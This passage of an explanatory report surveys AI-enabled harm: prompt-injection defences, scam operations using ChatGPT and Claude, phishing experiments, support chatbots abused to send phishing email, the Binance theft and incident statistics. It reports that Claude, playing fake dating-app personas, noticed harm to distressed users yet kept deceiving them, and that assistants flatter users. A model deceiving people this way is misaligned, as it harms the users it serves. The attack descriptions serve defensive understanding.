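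Besides training their models, developers can mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks before they reach the model. Willison accepts that this makes attacks harder, but an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so a filter that blocks known phrases will always miss some. He is also suspicious of products that promise to catch "95% of attacks". An attacker needs only one success, and if each of 20 different emails had an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

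Aim's researchers are more hopeful about detection. Ravia argues that defenders need a more precise name for what happened in EchoLeak. He proposes "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it with a family of older programming errors. Once engineers had identified one specific type, they could develop a defence that blocks it in most circumstances.

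Willison, commenting on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), sees the old failure to account for where text came from, rather than a new pattern that needs a name. Ravia's comparison also assumes that software can reliably tell when outside text has influenced the model, which is the point in dispute. Aim sold this kind of protection, so it had a commercial reason to be optimistic.

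Some researchers offer a stronger reply to David C by leaving the model as it is and redesigning the system around it. He cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH, as one of the first major publications on this approach. The redesign is meant to stop untrusted text from triggering a harmful action, even when the text confuses the model.

The accountant's assistant could work this way. When she asks for a summary of her messages, the software limits the task to reading messages and showing her text before it opens her inbox. A model without any tools then reads the emails and writes the summary. If the stranger's instructions confuse the model, the summary may be bad, but the model can't open a client's file or send an email. Ordinary program code enforces these limits and doesn't interpret language, so the stranger can't get around them by rewording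 his message.

David C recommends safeguards of this type and quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger has no right to open the accountant's files, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to open them either.

David C doubts that anyone can stop a model from being confused, while the designers claim only that a confused model need not do much harm, so both can be right. The designers' claim matters more for preventing theft, because the thief needs the assistant to act.

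An assistant is less useful if emails from outsiders can't set off actions involving private data. Suppose a real client emails the accountant to ask for a copy of last year's tax return. She would like her assistant to find it and send it, but a strict design would block this. A more flexible design would ask her to approve the message, which protects the client only if she reads what she is approving, and on a busy day she may not.

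Questions that need both internal and outside text are also hard to handle safely. If an employee asks Copilot what the company has promised a customer, Copilot has to combine internal files with the customer's emails, which could contain planted text. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages, but acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. Another approach is to let Copilot read everything but remove every outside address from its answers. This kind of safeguard failed in EchoLeak, although a rule that allows no outside addresses is easier to enforce than one with a long list of exceptions.

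Only the makers of an assistant can redesign it. Willison points out that redesign doesn't help people who connect tools from different suppliers to an assistant themselves. He advises them to avoid combining all three conditions, so someone who wants an assistant to read both their email and the open web has to make sure it can't send anything out.

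## How do criminals use assistants to commit fraud?

Most fraudsters who use AI use the assistant themselves. They open an account, ask for a translation or a picture, and send the result to people who may never have talked to an assistant. By contrast, a thief who plants instructions in an email needs a victim who has an assistant.

Much of the evidence comes from developers, who publish reports on the scammers they have banned. OpenAI divides a scam into contact, emotional pressure and payment, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, notes that contact and pressure can come together, as when a stranger texts an offer of implausibly high pay for very little work.

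Criminals can use an assistant for part of the work at each stage of a fraud, and for much of the office work behind it. Swindlers carried out the same stages by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century.

| Stage | What the scammer needs | What assistants have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | People who reply | Advertisements, cold messages, translations, dating profiles |
| Emotional pressure | Trust, excitement or fear, sometimes kept up for weeks | Life stories for invented people, replies in their voices |
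| Payment | A believable reason to pay | Forged notices and trading screens, messages explaining new fees |
| Running the business | Staff, records and accounts | Schedules, translations between managers and workers, reports on victims |

Most of scammers' requests to assistants are simple, and translation is a typical one, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). Translation removes the clumsy language that used to give many scams away, and it lets a gang approach people whose language none of its members speaks.

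Keeping up an invented character is harder. One operation, probably in Cambodia, had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of invented investment experts and of employees at trading firms that did not exist. When targets wrote back, the scammers often pasted in the message and asked for a reply in character. Another operation sent Americans invitations to WhatsApp groups about investing, one of which reached an OpenAI investigator. In these groups, the scammers wrote every part of a conversation among half a dozen supposed investors, some confident and some hesitant, and translated it all from Chinese in a single block.

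Scammers use assistants to forge paperwork that helps them get victims to pay. In a case OpenAI calls False Witness, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT to produce material for at least six fake law firms, including a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. They told victims they would charge nothing until they had recovered the money, then demanded a 15% "service fee" before paying it out. They also produced confidentiality agreements, which discouraged victims from asking anyone else for advice. Even in this operation, the scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate.

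### The scam centre in Poipet

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single operation. After a tip from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. Their operators probably worked in or near Poipet, a city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds and human trafficking.

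The network ran several kinds of fraud at once and combined them. Some members courted people under false names and later suggested investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered bonuses from gambling sites, or posed as police and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. The network used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and to help with research for dating profiles. ChatGPT also generated pictures of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, as well as a cryptocurrency trading screen showing fake profits.

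The messages promised guaranteed returns, used romantic language and set deadlines for bonuses that did not exist. They also told targets to keep the conversations secret, which stopped friends who might have recognised the fraud from finding out. Victims then had to pay an activation fee, an invented fine or a deposit to unlock a reward, and send a screenshot of the transfer as proof.

Some of the people typing these requests may have been victims too. Users in the network made social media advertisements that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits for "chatter" jobs in Poipet. They also kept records of workers' debts, pay deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations discussed apparent detention, escape attempts and whether people forced by traffickers to run scams could face prosecution. OpenAI could not establish any one person's circumstances, but the records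 fit a well-documented pattern in which gangs in Southeast Asia recruit workers with false job offers and hold them through debt and coercion.

Nobody knows how much the operation stole. The scammers' messages suggest it may have dealt with hundreds of targets and mention individual victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. Workers might have exaggerated to please their managers, and the network may have had other conversations that never passed through ChatGPT.

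### A romance scam with an automated receptionist

In Poipet, people acted as intermediaries between ChatGPT and the victims. An operation that OpenAI calls Date Bait, which also very likely came from Cambodia, used software to communicate with some victims directly.

One scam operation advertised a high-end dating service called "Klub Romantis" on social media, aiming at young Indonesian men with an interest in golf, yachts or fine dining. A link in the advertisement led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. After a man had chosen from a menu of women and relationships, the chatbot sent him to Telegram, where human workers using ChatGPT handled part of the conversation and automated software handled the rest. He was invited to join a dating platform, where he saw a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on their prizes.

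A "mentor" then took over and pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee and tried to collect as much as he could pay, a step they called the "kill". Once he had paid, they blocked him.

The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, help maintain the website and write daily reports that estimated a "kill" value for each target. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. It bases that estimate mainly on what the scammers typed, which suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day.

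The chatbot dealt with men who had only just clicked on an advertisement, most of whom would presumably never pay. Human workers stayed involved in the part of the conversation that led to payment.

### Dating apps full of invented people

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes one fraud case, which is the clearest example of automation at scale. An app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps with Claude's help and advertised them as having only human users, but used Claude to play most of those users. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 fake personas that had talked to at least 25,000 real people, mainly in the United States.

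About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call or social media follow. These workers did what Claude could not, such as appear on a live call, so a user who grew suspicious could meet a real person. For their text messages, a smaller model from another developer proposed three replies, and the worker tapped one.

Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. A person writing one message a minute for 12 hours a day would produce about 10,000 in that time, so the studio would have needed more than 230 people to match it.

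Users paid for the conversation itself. Messages used up an allowance, which users refilled with coins they bought in the app. The scheme needed no final demand like the one that ended Date Bait, and someone who spent a little each week might never discover the fraud. Anthropic gives no figure for the losses.

Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app, and the conversations did not show the charges or the false advertising. The messages were fraudulent because the studio had told users they were talking to a person, whereas a Replika customer knows that the affectionate character is software. But lack of information does not explain every failure. In a few cases, including some in which a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and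 still answered as the invented person.

### What the companies can see

Developers can report only the misuse they detect on their own models. A careless criminal is easier to catch, and Date Bait had at least one, a user who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". A gang that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no conversations for a developer to find. The dating-app studio divided its work between models from several developers, so no developer could see the whole operation in its own records.

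The published cases are unrepresentative even of the misuse that developers find. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse.

Potential victims use assistants too. In an October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. It had seen people use ChatGPT to identify scams in connection with every operation in the report. The ratio leaves out scams that OpenAI failed to detect. It also doesn't measure how many people each use affects. A scammer can send one generated message to thousands of phones, while a person who asks about a suspicious text usually protects only themselves.

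A safeguard that refused to discuss scams would therefore turn away many people who need help. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, tested whether a filter could distinguish people who wanted to manipulate somebody from people who feared that somebody was manipulating them. They wrote 110 requests, balanced between the two groups, and gave them to an agent running on Llama 3.2, a small open model. With a filter designed for relationships, the agent refused manipulative requests 33.6 percentage points more often than with a general safety instruction, and gave victims protective advice 39.1 points more often.

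A second model, used as a judge, found no harmful help in the filtered answers. This is partly because the filter used the same judge's scores to decide which answers to block. Human readers might find harmful answers that both the filter and the judge missed. The filter also had an advantage that Claude lacked on the dating apps, because the manipulative requests came from the manipulator rather than the person being deceived.

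### Does AI make a scam more convincing?

Measuring how much harm an assistant adds requires comparing scams with and without it. A few experiments allow that comparison, but a banned account doesn't, because nobody knows how the same gang would have done without AI.

In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues published *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. The researchers divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded how many clicked a link in the email they received.

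| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Personalised email by human experts | 54% |
| Personalised email by AI alone | 54% |
| Personalised email by AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, each person accounts for roughly four percentage points, so the three personalised versions did equally well. They all did much better than the generic email, an improvement a human expert could also achieve. AI changes how much work this takes. An expert has to research every recipient and write to each one separately, which is worth doing for a company's finance director but rarely for a retiree.

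In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Simon Lermen sent AI-generated phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11%, or about 12 people, fell for them. The study didn't compare these emails with ones written by people, so it doesn't show that AI made them more effective. The rate was lower than in the first experiment, but the participants in that experiment received different emails, so the difference doesn't mean that older people are more careful.

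A romance scam depends on a long conversation, which is harder to automate than an email. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims of such scams and 145 people with inside knowledge of them, and concluded that 87% of the labour was structured conversation that a model could take over. They also ran a small blinded study in which participants chatted for a week with human operators and with a model. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, while 18% did what the human operators asked.

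That is the best evidence so far that a model can be better than people at this kind of deception, not just cheaper. But real romance scams can last for months and end with a demand for savings. People who do a small favour for a friendly stranger after a week may still refuse to send money.

Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-scam conversations through popular safety filters, which detected none of them. The early weeks of such a scam are mostly friendly talk, so a filter that checks for harmful sentences finds nothing to flag. Anthropic ran into the same problem a few months later on the dating apps.

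### When a company's chatbot sends the phishing email

The criminals described so far had their own accounts, but outsiders can also use an assistant that a company has put on its website. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher at Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing companies' customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in rewards from those companies. De Ceukelaire presented the results at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas.

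Many chatbots can email a customer a copy of the conversation. Some that De Ceukelaire tested did not properly check who was asking. He made a request appear to come from a genuine customer and told the chatbot what to do. It then composed what amounted to a phishing email and sent it from the company's real support address to a person he chose. This was research, and no customer lost anything.

People are often advised to check the sender's address to spot phishing. That check would not catch such an email, because the company's own system sent it from a genuine address.

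Heaton distinguishes this from prompt injection. A chatbot that never mistook a document for an instruction could still send the email, because it acts for people without verifying who they are. The distinction is useful for a business, which can't repair the underlying model but can check what its chatbot is allowed to do. Heaton recommends listing every permitted action, finding out how the chatbot verifies a sender, and requiring a second check, ideally by a person, on anything that moves money, data or access. His consultancy sells reviews of this kind, though drawing up the list costs a business little.

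Criminals have already exploited people's trust in a company's email address without using a chatbot. CybersecAsia's *Scammers abuse popular collaboration tools to send phishing emails* (2026) describes how they misused the feature that lets OpenAI's customers invite colleagues to a team. The invitations came from a trusted domain and carried spam or lures for telephone scams. An ordinary form that emails any address a stranger enters has the same weakness as the chatbots. A language model makes this weakness worse because it can also write the message, whereas a form usually sends a fixed text with a few blanks filled in.

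### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers used an AI tool belonging to Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, during a theft of about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives Binance's account.

The attack began in June, when an employee who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. They had advertised their version so that it appeared above the real one in search results, according to a person familiar with the incident. Binance discovered the tampered tool, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

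In September, another engineer who was looking for a new job interviewed with a fake company, including a video meeting with its supposed chief executive, and downloaded malicious code as part of the process. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers.

Nine days later, they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes, then moved bitcoin and other currencies. The transfers continued for nearly four hours while Binance tried to block them. The company froze about $2.85 billion in assets but cannot reach the remaining $3.45 billion or so. It is repaying its customers.

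Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded that AI is "making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal instead argues that the victim's use of AI was new, not the attacker's. He says the poisoned download, false recruiter, reused passwords and overly broad permission were all classic methods that didn't require an AI model.

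Segal's account fits the published sequence better than Zhao's. Fake job interviews in particular are a well-known technique of North Korean hackers. Zhao also has a reason to prefer his version, because an attack that AI made possible reflects less badly on the exchange than one that began with a tampered download. The attackers could still have used a model to speed up steps that don't require one, such as inventing the company or writing to the engineer, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

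It is also unclear how much the internal tool contributed. Segal says only that the attackers used it "as part of reaching" the two developers' computers. They may have tricked the model into exceeding its role or given it requests that it would have carried out for any employee at that keyboard. Better resistance to prompt injection might have helped in the first case, but not in the second, where the tool, like the support chatbots, could not have detected that the person asking was an impostor. Perhaps the attackers could have reached the two computers without the tool, but more slowly.

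Segal's practical advice has little to do with AI. He recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report such a mistake, because an engineer who reports a suspected fake interview has to admit to looking for another job. Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, but neither measure requires it.

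### New methods or cheaper labour?

Anthropic and OpenAI have described AI's effect on fraud very differently. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) states that criminals use AI at all stages of fraud, from analysing stolen data to creating false identities. In October, OpenAI found that most of the scammers it had banned were adding AI to their existing routines. All the scam operations it had identified that year used AI mainly to work faster or on a larger scale.

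Part of the difference comes from how the companies choose their cases. OpenAI was describing most of what it had disrupted, while Anthropic was reporting on sophisticated cases it had investigated in depth. Both accounts can be accurate if criminals are using new methods but only rarely. Neither company is neutral, since each is judging the effects of a product it sells.

In Anthropic's strongest example, North Korean workers defraud employers by hiding their identity to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies. Their salaries help to pay for the country's weapons programmes. These workers used to need extensive technical training, but the ones Anthropic studied appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. Programming made up 87% of their activity, so they used Claude much more for the work itself than for interviews. AI seems to have removed the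 shortage of skilled people that once limited the scheme.

The evidence that AI lets unskilled people carry out advanced attacks is stronger for breaking into computers than for deceiving people. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals whose AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data from dozens of companies. One criminal also used Claude to develop a shop that sells stolen payment-card records to other fraudsters. The fake dating apps, by contrast, used no new technique for misusing a model. They were a much larger version of a Telegram bot that Anthropic found in 2025, which wrote dating messages for scammers.

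Sending more well-written messages doesn't necessarily bring in more victims. OpenAI compared the scams and propaganda campaigns in its February report and concluded that AI-generated content did not seem decisive by itself. Targeted advertising appeared to be a key reason Date Bait reached so many men. A gang also needs ways to receive the money, and no assistant in these cases provided them.

Fraud could grow a great deal without any change in method if models make it cheaper to carry out. In a hypothetical example, a romance scammer pays a worker $30 for the hours that each target takes, and one target in 100 eventually sends $2,000. The average income is $20 per target, so the scammer loses $10 on each and gives up. If a model can hold the same conversations for $3, he earns $17 per target at the same success rate and can profitably approach thousands of people he would previously have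 ignored.

Real gangs may save less than this. A compound that holds its workers through debt already pays them very little, and advertisements cost the same whether a person or an AI answers the replies. Roberts (2026) predicts in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* that AI will soon "turbocharge" thefts like that one. Evidence from the dating apps suggests that the volume of scams that depend on conversation is already increasing, although nobody has measured how much more money the increase brings in.

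## How much harm has been recorded?

The closest thing to an official figure for AI-assisted fraud comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime, mainly from Americans. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first with a section on AI. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of its 1,008,597 complaints. They reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.877 billion total.

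The average loss reported in AI-related complaints was about $39,900, almost twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the type of crime, so it is not evidence that AI doubles what a scammer can take.

| | All complaints | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 |
| Total loss | $20.877 billion | $893 million |
| Average loss | $20,700 | $39,900 |
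| Average loss in investment fraud | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Average loss in everything else | $13,100 | $14,500 |

Investment fraud costs victims far more than most online crime, and it accounts for 19.5% of AI-related complaints but only 7.2% of all complaints. Even if AI made no difference to the size of a loss, the larger share of investment fraud would give AI-related complaints an average loss of 0.195 × $118,500 + 0.805 × $13,100, or about $34,000. The larger share therefore explains roughly two thirds of the gap in average loss.

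Within investment fraud, reported losses were still about 22% higher in AI-related complaints. AI may have made those frauds more convincing, but scammers may also save deepfakes for richer targets, and people who lost more may describe the crime in more detail and so be more likely to mention AI. The breakdown by crime type is approximate because the FBI's tables give a type for only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints.

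### What makes a complaint "AI-related"

The FBI counts any complaint that refers to AI as AI-related, so the total depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. A mother who hears her daughter's cloned voice begging for money may later realise that a machine produced it, but someone who received a well-translated message from the scam centre in Poipet would have seen only fluent text.

Undetected AI use probably matters most in romance scams, where a model can take over much of the conversation. Only 2.7% of complaints about these scams mentioned AI, and those complaints accounted for $19 million of the $929 million lost. The FBI also cites the gap in investment fraud, where AI-related losses were $632 million out of $8.6 billion, as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But the gap would look the same if most of those scammers had not used AI, so it can't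 show how many victims missed it.

The label can also include scams that didn't use AI, since a victim of a fake "AI trading" platform would probably mention AI even if the scammers had used none. The total also combines text from assistants with deepfake videos and cloned voices. The FBI gives a separate figure for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams, but there is no such figure for assistants.

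Reclassifying a single crime could greatly change the total. If the FBI counted the $6.3 billion Binance theft as AI-related because the attackers used an internal AI tool, it would add about seven times the AI-related total for 2025.

Other official figures provide little basis for comparison. AARP, an American organisation for older people, also cites the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which put losses to investment scams at $7.9 billion in 2025, but AARP's only AI figures come from the FBI. The two agencies' totals can't simply be added together, because a victim may complain to both. People aged 60 and over reported 39% of the FBI's AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so there is no clear sign that AI has shifted fraud towards older people.

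### How researchers count incidents

Researchers also count incidents, which lets them include harms that can't be measured in money. The AI Incident Database collects press reports of harm from AI. Anyone can submit a case, and its editors search for more. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined this database with the public collection that Abercrombie and colleagues used. They kept 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, pictures, audio or video.

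Two of the researchers read the reports and recorded up to two harms for each incident. When a report did not establish whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake.

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at the conversations themselves. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the same database and other sources, and kept 68 in which a text chatbot could have harmed the business that deployed it and much of the exchange was public.

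Two simpler counts use only the database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts by theme the 148 entries added between May and July 2026. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews classified 346 incidents from 2025.

| Collection | Fraud | Privacy loss | Manipulation | Biased output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 499 incidents | 10% (financial loss) | 9% | 1% | 2% (stereotyping) |
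| Le Jeune and colleagues, 68 chatbot failures | No category | No figure | No category | 8% |
| Atherton, 148 new entries | 18% (scams and impersonation) | 8% (includes misuse of a person's likeness) | No category | No category |
| Cybernews, 346 incidents | 38% | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Most of the fraud in these collections did not depend on an assistant. Cybernews found deepfakes in 107 of its 132 fraud cases. An assistant might have played the main part in the other 25, which are 7% of all the incidents it collected. The financial cases that Li and colleagues linked to malicious use were also mostly deepfake scams, extortion and similar frauds. Fewer than half of their 499 incidents involved a system that produced text.

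Li and colleagues classed 47 incidents under privacy and security, and these most often involved developers gathering training data without permission. At most 13 involved the disclosure or exposure of private information, the categories closest to a leak. They classed only four incidents as manipulation. They put another 95 under political manipulation, but these largely involved fake material about politicians and current events, not an assistant manipulating its own user.

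The apparent causes of harm also depend on which cases are chosen. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, or 40%, more than any other cause. MIT published a language model's classification of the whole AI Incident Database, in which malicious actors also rank first, mainly because of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. But Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of the chatbot failures they studied to flaws in the model and only 15% to deliberate abuse. Misinformation was the most common problem they found, at 33%.

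They could hardly have found much fraud, because scammers don't publish their conversations with an assistant and usually harm the people they scam rather than the company that supplies the assistant.

### What press reports can't show

Atherton warns readers not to treat the size of each group as a measure of how often a harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 new entries come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed manipulated videos around its election, then searched local news for earlier cases. A similar search for leaks in another country would change each group's share of the entries again.

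Large and small cases also count equally. In one entry, scammers asked a Florida couple to pay a vet's bill for their missing puppy, using an AI-generated picture as proof. Another entry is a cryptocurrency scam of nearly $1 million aimed at an older person in Ontario. The takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant are a single entry, and the March leak inside Meta that followed an agent's bad advice is another. Atherton filed the leak under agents and cybersecurity rather than privacy.

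Li and colleagues expect the press to over-report sensational subjects that the public understands, such as deepfakes. A fake video of a prime minister is more newsworthy than a support chatbot that sent one customer's address to another. Companies also have little reason to publicise problems they find in their own products.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* finds cases with software rather than editors. Its data come from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In late November 2026, the monitor listed about 19,349 incidents and hazards.

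A hazard is something that could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so. The monitor classed eight of the first 16 entries for 24 November as hazards, including a protest in London and a Greek company's plan for a defence subsidiary. The incidents included a Canadian police warning about romance scams, which counts as one entry no matter how many people lost money.

Trends in these collections are also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. More people used AI and more journalists wrote about it over that time, so the risk to each user may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The OECD notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, but that could be because newspapers now cover AI companies' profits and products more.

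### Vulnerabilities, incidents and losses

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, an incident is an event in which something went wrong, and a loss is the harm it caused someone. EchoLeak was a critical vulnerability with no known victims. The theft through Salesloft's Drift was an incident that may have affected 700 organisations, but that figure doesn't measure their losses. A rise in reported vulnerabilities may be good news if it means that researchers are finding flaws before criminals do.

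Fraud has the best loss figures because victims usually lose a specific amount of money. AARP notes that fraud is still under-reported. Some victims are too ashamed to report it, and others, such as customers of the fake dating apps, may never realize they were deceived. Even OpenAI could not determine how much the Poipet network had stolen.

Some losses may instead be counted twice. The FBI recorded $1.4 billion in complaints about cryptocurrency recovery scams, which work like the fake law firms' scheme. It warns that this sum may include what victims lost in the original scam.

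Researchers publish many vulnerabilities that could leak data, but there are few figures for losses from leaks. The FBI received 1,204 AI-related complaints about breaches of personal data, with losses of $18.8 million. "AI-related" means only that the complaint mentioned AI, so the breaches did not necessarily come from an assistant. The total also leaves out non-financial harm, which can be serious, as when a stranger reads someone's messages about suicide. The victim may never find out. Counts of exposed records, such as the 300 million messages in Chat & Ask AI's open database, include everything a stranger could have read, whether or not anyone misused it.

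Manipulation is the hardest to count. It is often legal, and the FBI has no category for an assistant that manipulates its own user. An airline customer whose assistant talks them out of a refund is unlikely to complain if the advice seemed helpful, as it did to most participants in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. Incident databases define an incident as a single event, so they would also miss a gradual change in someone's judgement.

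The available figures come from experiments, which measure how far an assistant can shift a decision, and from the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, which estimated how often conversations carry a risk. Multiplying these figures wouldn't give the number of people harmed, because the assistant had a hidden goal in the experiments but presumably had none in most of the Claude conversations. A researcher would first need to know how many operators set such goals, which operators have little reason to disclose.

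## Are these harms more consequential than biased output?

Nobody can total the harm from manipulation, leaks and fraud and compare it with the harm from biased output, because too much of both goes unrecorded. Any comparison has to start from how each affects people.

Output bias means systematic differences in how a model describes different groups of people or in what it offers them. Suppose a letting agency uses an assistant to write its advertisements and answer its applicants. The assistant may show bias that doesn't affect who gets a flat, such as describing every landlord as a man, or bias that does, such as offering viewings sooner to applicants with English surnames.

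### Depiction and allocation

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished allocative from representational harm in 2017, and Crawford presented the distinction that year in a keynote at a machine learning conference, as Gizmodo reported. Allocative harm occurs when people from particular groups unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans and housing. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) divides it into lost opportunities and economic losses. Representational harm occurs when a system's output affects what people believe about a group and, as a result, the group's standing in society. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that labels pictures of female doctors "nurse".

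*The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes allocative harms as immediate, easy to quantify and limited in time, whereas representational harms change beliefs and attitudes over a long period. Katzman and colleagues add that representational harm affects every member of a group rather than specific individuals. For example, a doctor whose patient mistakes her for a nurse can't trace the mistake to a particular picture.

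How a model depicts people can still matter a great deal. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, cite the view that portraying Black people as inherently more criminal is harmful whether or not an employer acts on it. Such beliefs often lead to allocative harm later. However, *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that researchers rarely benchmark the real-world disparities caused by language models' text, so there is little basis for estimating how many lost jobs or refused loans result from stereotypes in a model's answers.

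### The case for ranking them above bias

The argument that manipulation, leaks and fraud are worse than biased output has five premises. The table lists each one alongside a mild case of biased depiction, a story in which an assistant makes every nurse a woman and every doctor a man.

| Premise | Example | The stereotyped story |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable person loses money, data or an account | A shopper pays a cloned shop that delivers nothing | No reader can name a loss |
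| An adversary searches for the failure and repeats it | A thief finds an email that makes an assistant reveal files | Nobody usually profits from causing it |
| The assistant's output is itself an action | An agent sends a payment | Somebody has to believe the story and act on it |
| The loss often can't be undone | A landlord can't unlearn a tenant's medical appointment | The writer can change the story, though an impression may last |
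| One flaw serves many thefts | The same gap in Copilot could expose any company that uses it | The stereotype recurs in many stories, with a small effect each time |

The number of harms depends most on whether there is an adversary. Suppose an assistant wrongly reveals a customer's address in 1 of 10,000 ordinary conversations. Over 50,000 conversations, it would reveal about five addresses, mostly to people who have no use for them. If a thief discovered how to cause the same failure at will, 50,000 attempts would yield 50,000 addresses. Even if the trick worked only one time in ten, he would get 5,000, a thousand times as many as chance would produce. A tester sampling ordinary conversations would measure the same rate, 1 in 10,000, before and after the thief's discovery.

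Attackers also adapt to new defenses, whereas nobody is working to get stereotypes past each new correction. After Microsoft closed the routes that EchoLeak used, researchers found others, and criminals could do the same.

However, many of these harms involve no adversary. Nobody attacked the ChatGPT users whose shared chats appeared in Google results, and assistants trained on approval flatter people without anyone intending it. A more serious problem is that the table compares these harms with biased depictions of people, while the best-documented cases of bias concern decisions about homes, benefits and jobs. Those systems were scoring tools rather than conversational assistants, but a recruiter who asks a language model to assess applicants is using it in much the same way.

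### A score that refused a tenant

Mary Louis applied to rent a home and received an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The service used a score from SafeRent Solutions, a company that screens tenants for landlords. Louis and others sued in 2022.

Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, explains their complaint in *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*. They objected that the score counted debts unrelated to renting but ignored housing vouchers, through which public authorities pay on average more than 73% of a holder's rent. At that rate, a tenant whose rent is $2,000 would pay less than $540 of it.

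A score like this can disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants even if nobody enters their race. The firm cites an Urban Institute study that found median credit scores in October 2021 were 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. A landlord who relies on credit history will therefore tend to turn away more Black and Hispanic applicants. Whether that is unfair depends partly on how well credit history predicts unpaid rent, and it is presumably a weaker predictor when a public authority pays most of the rent.

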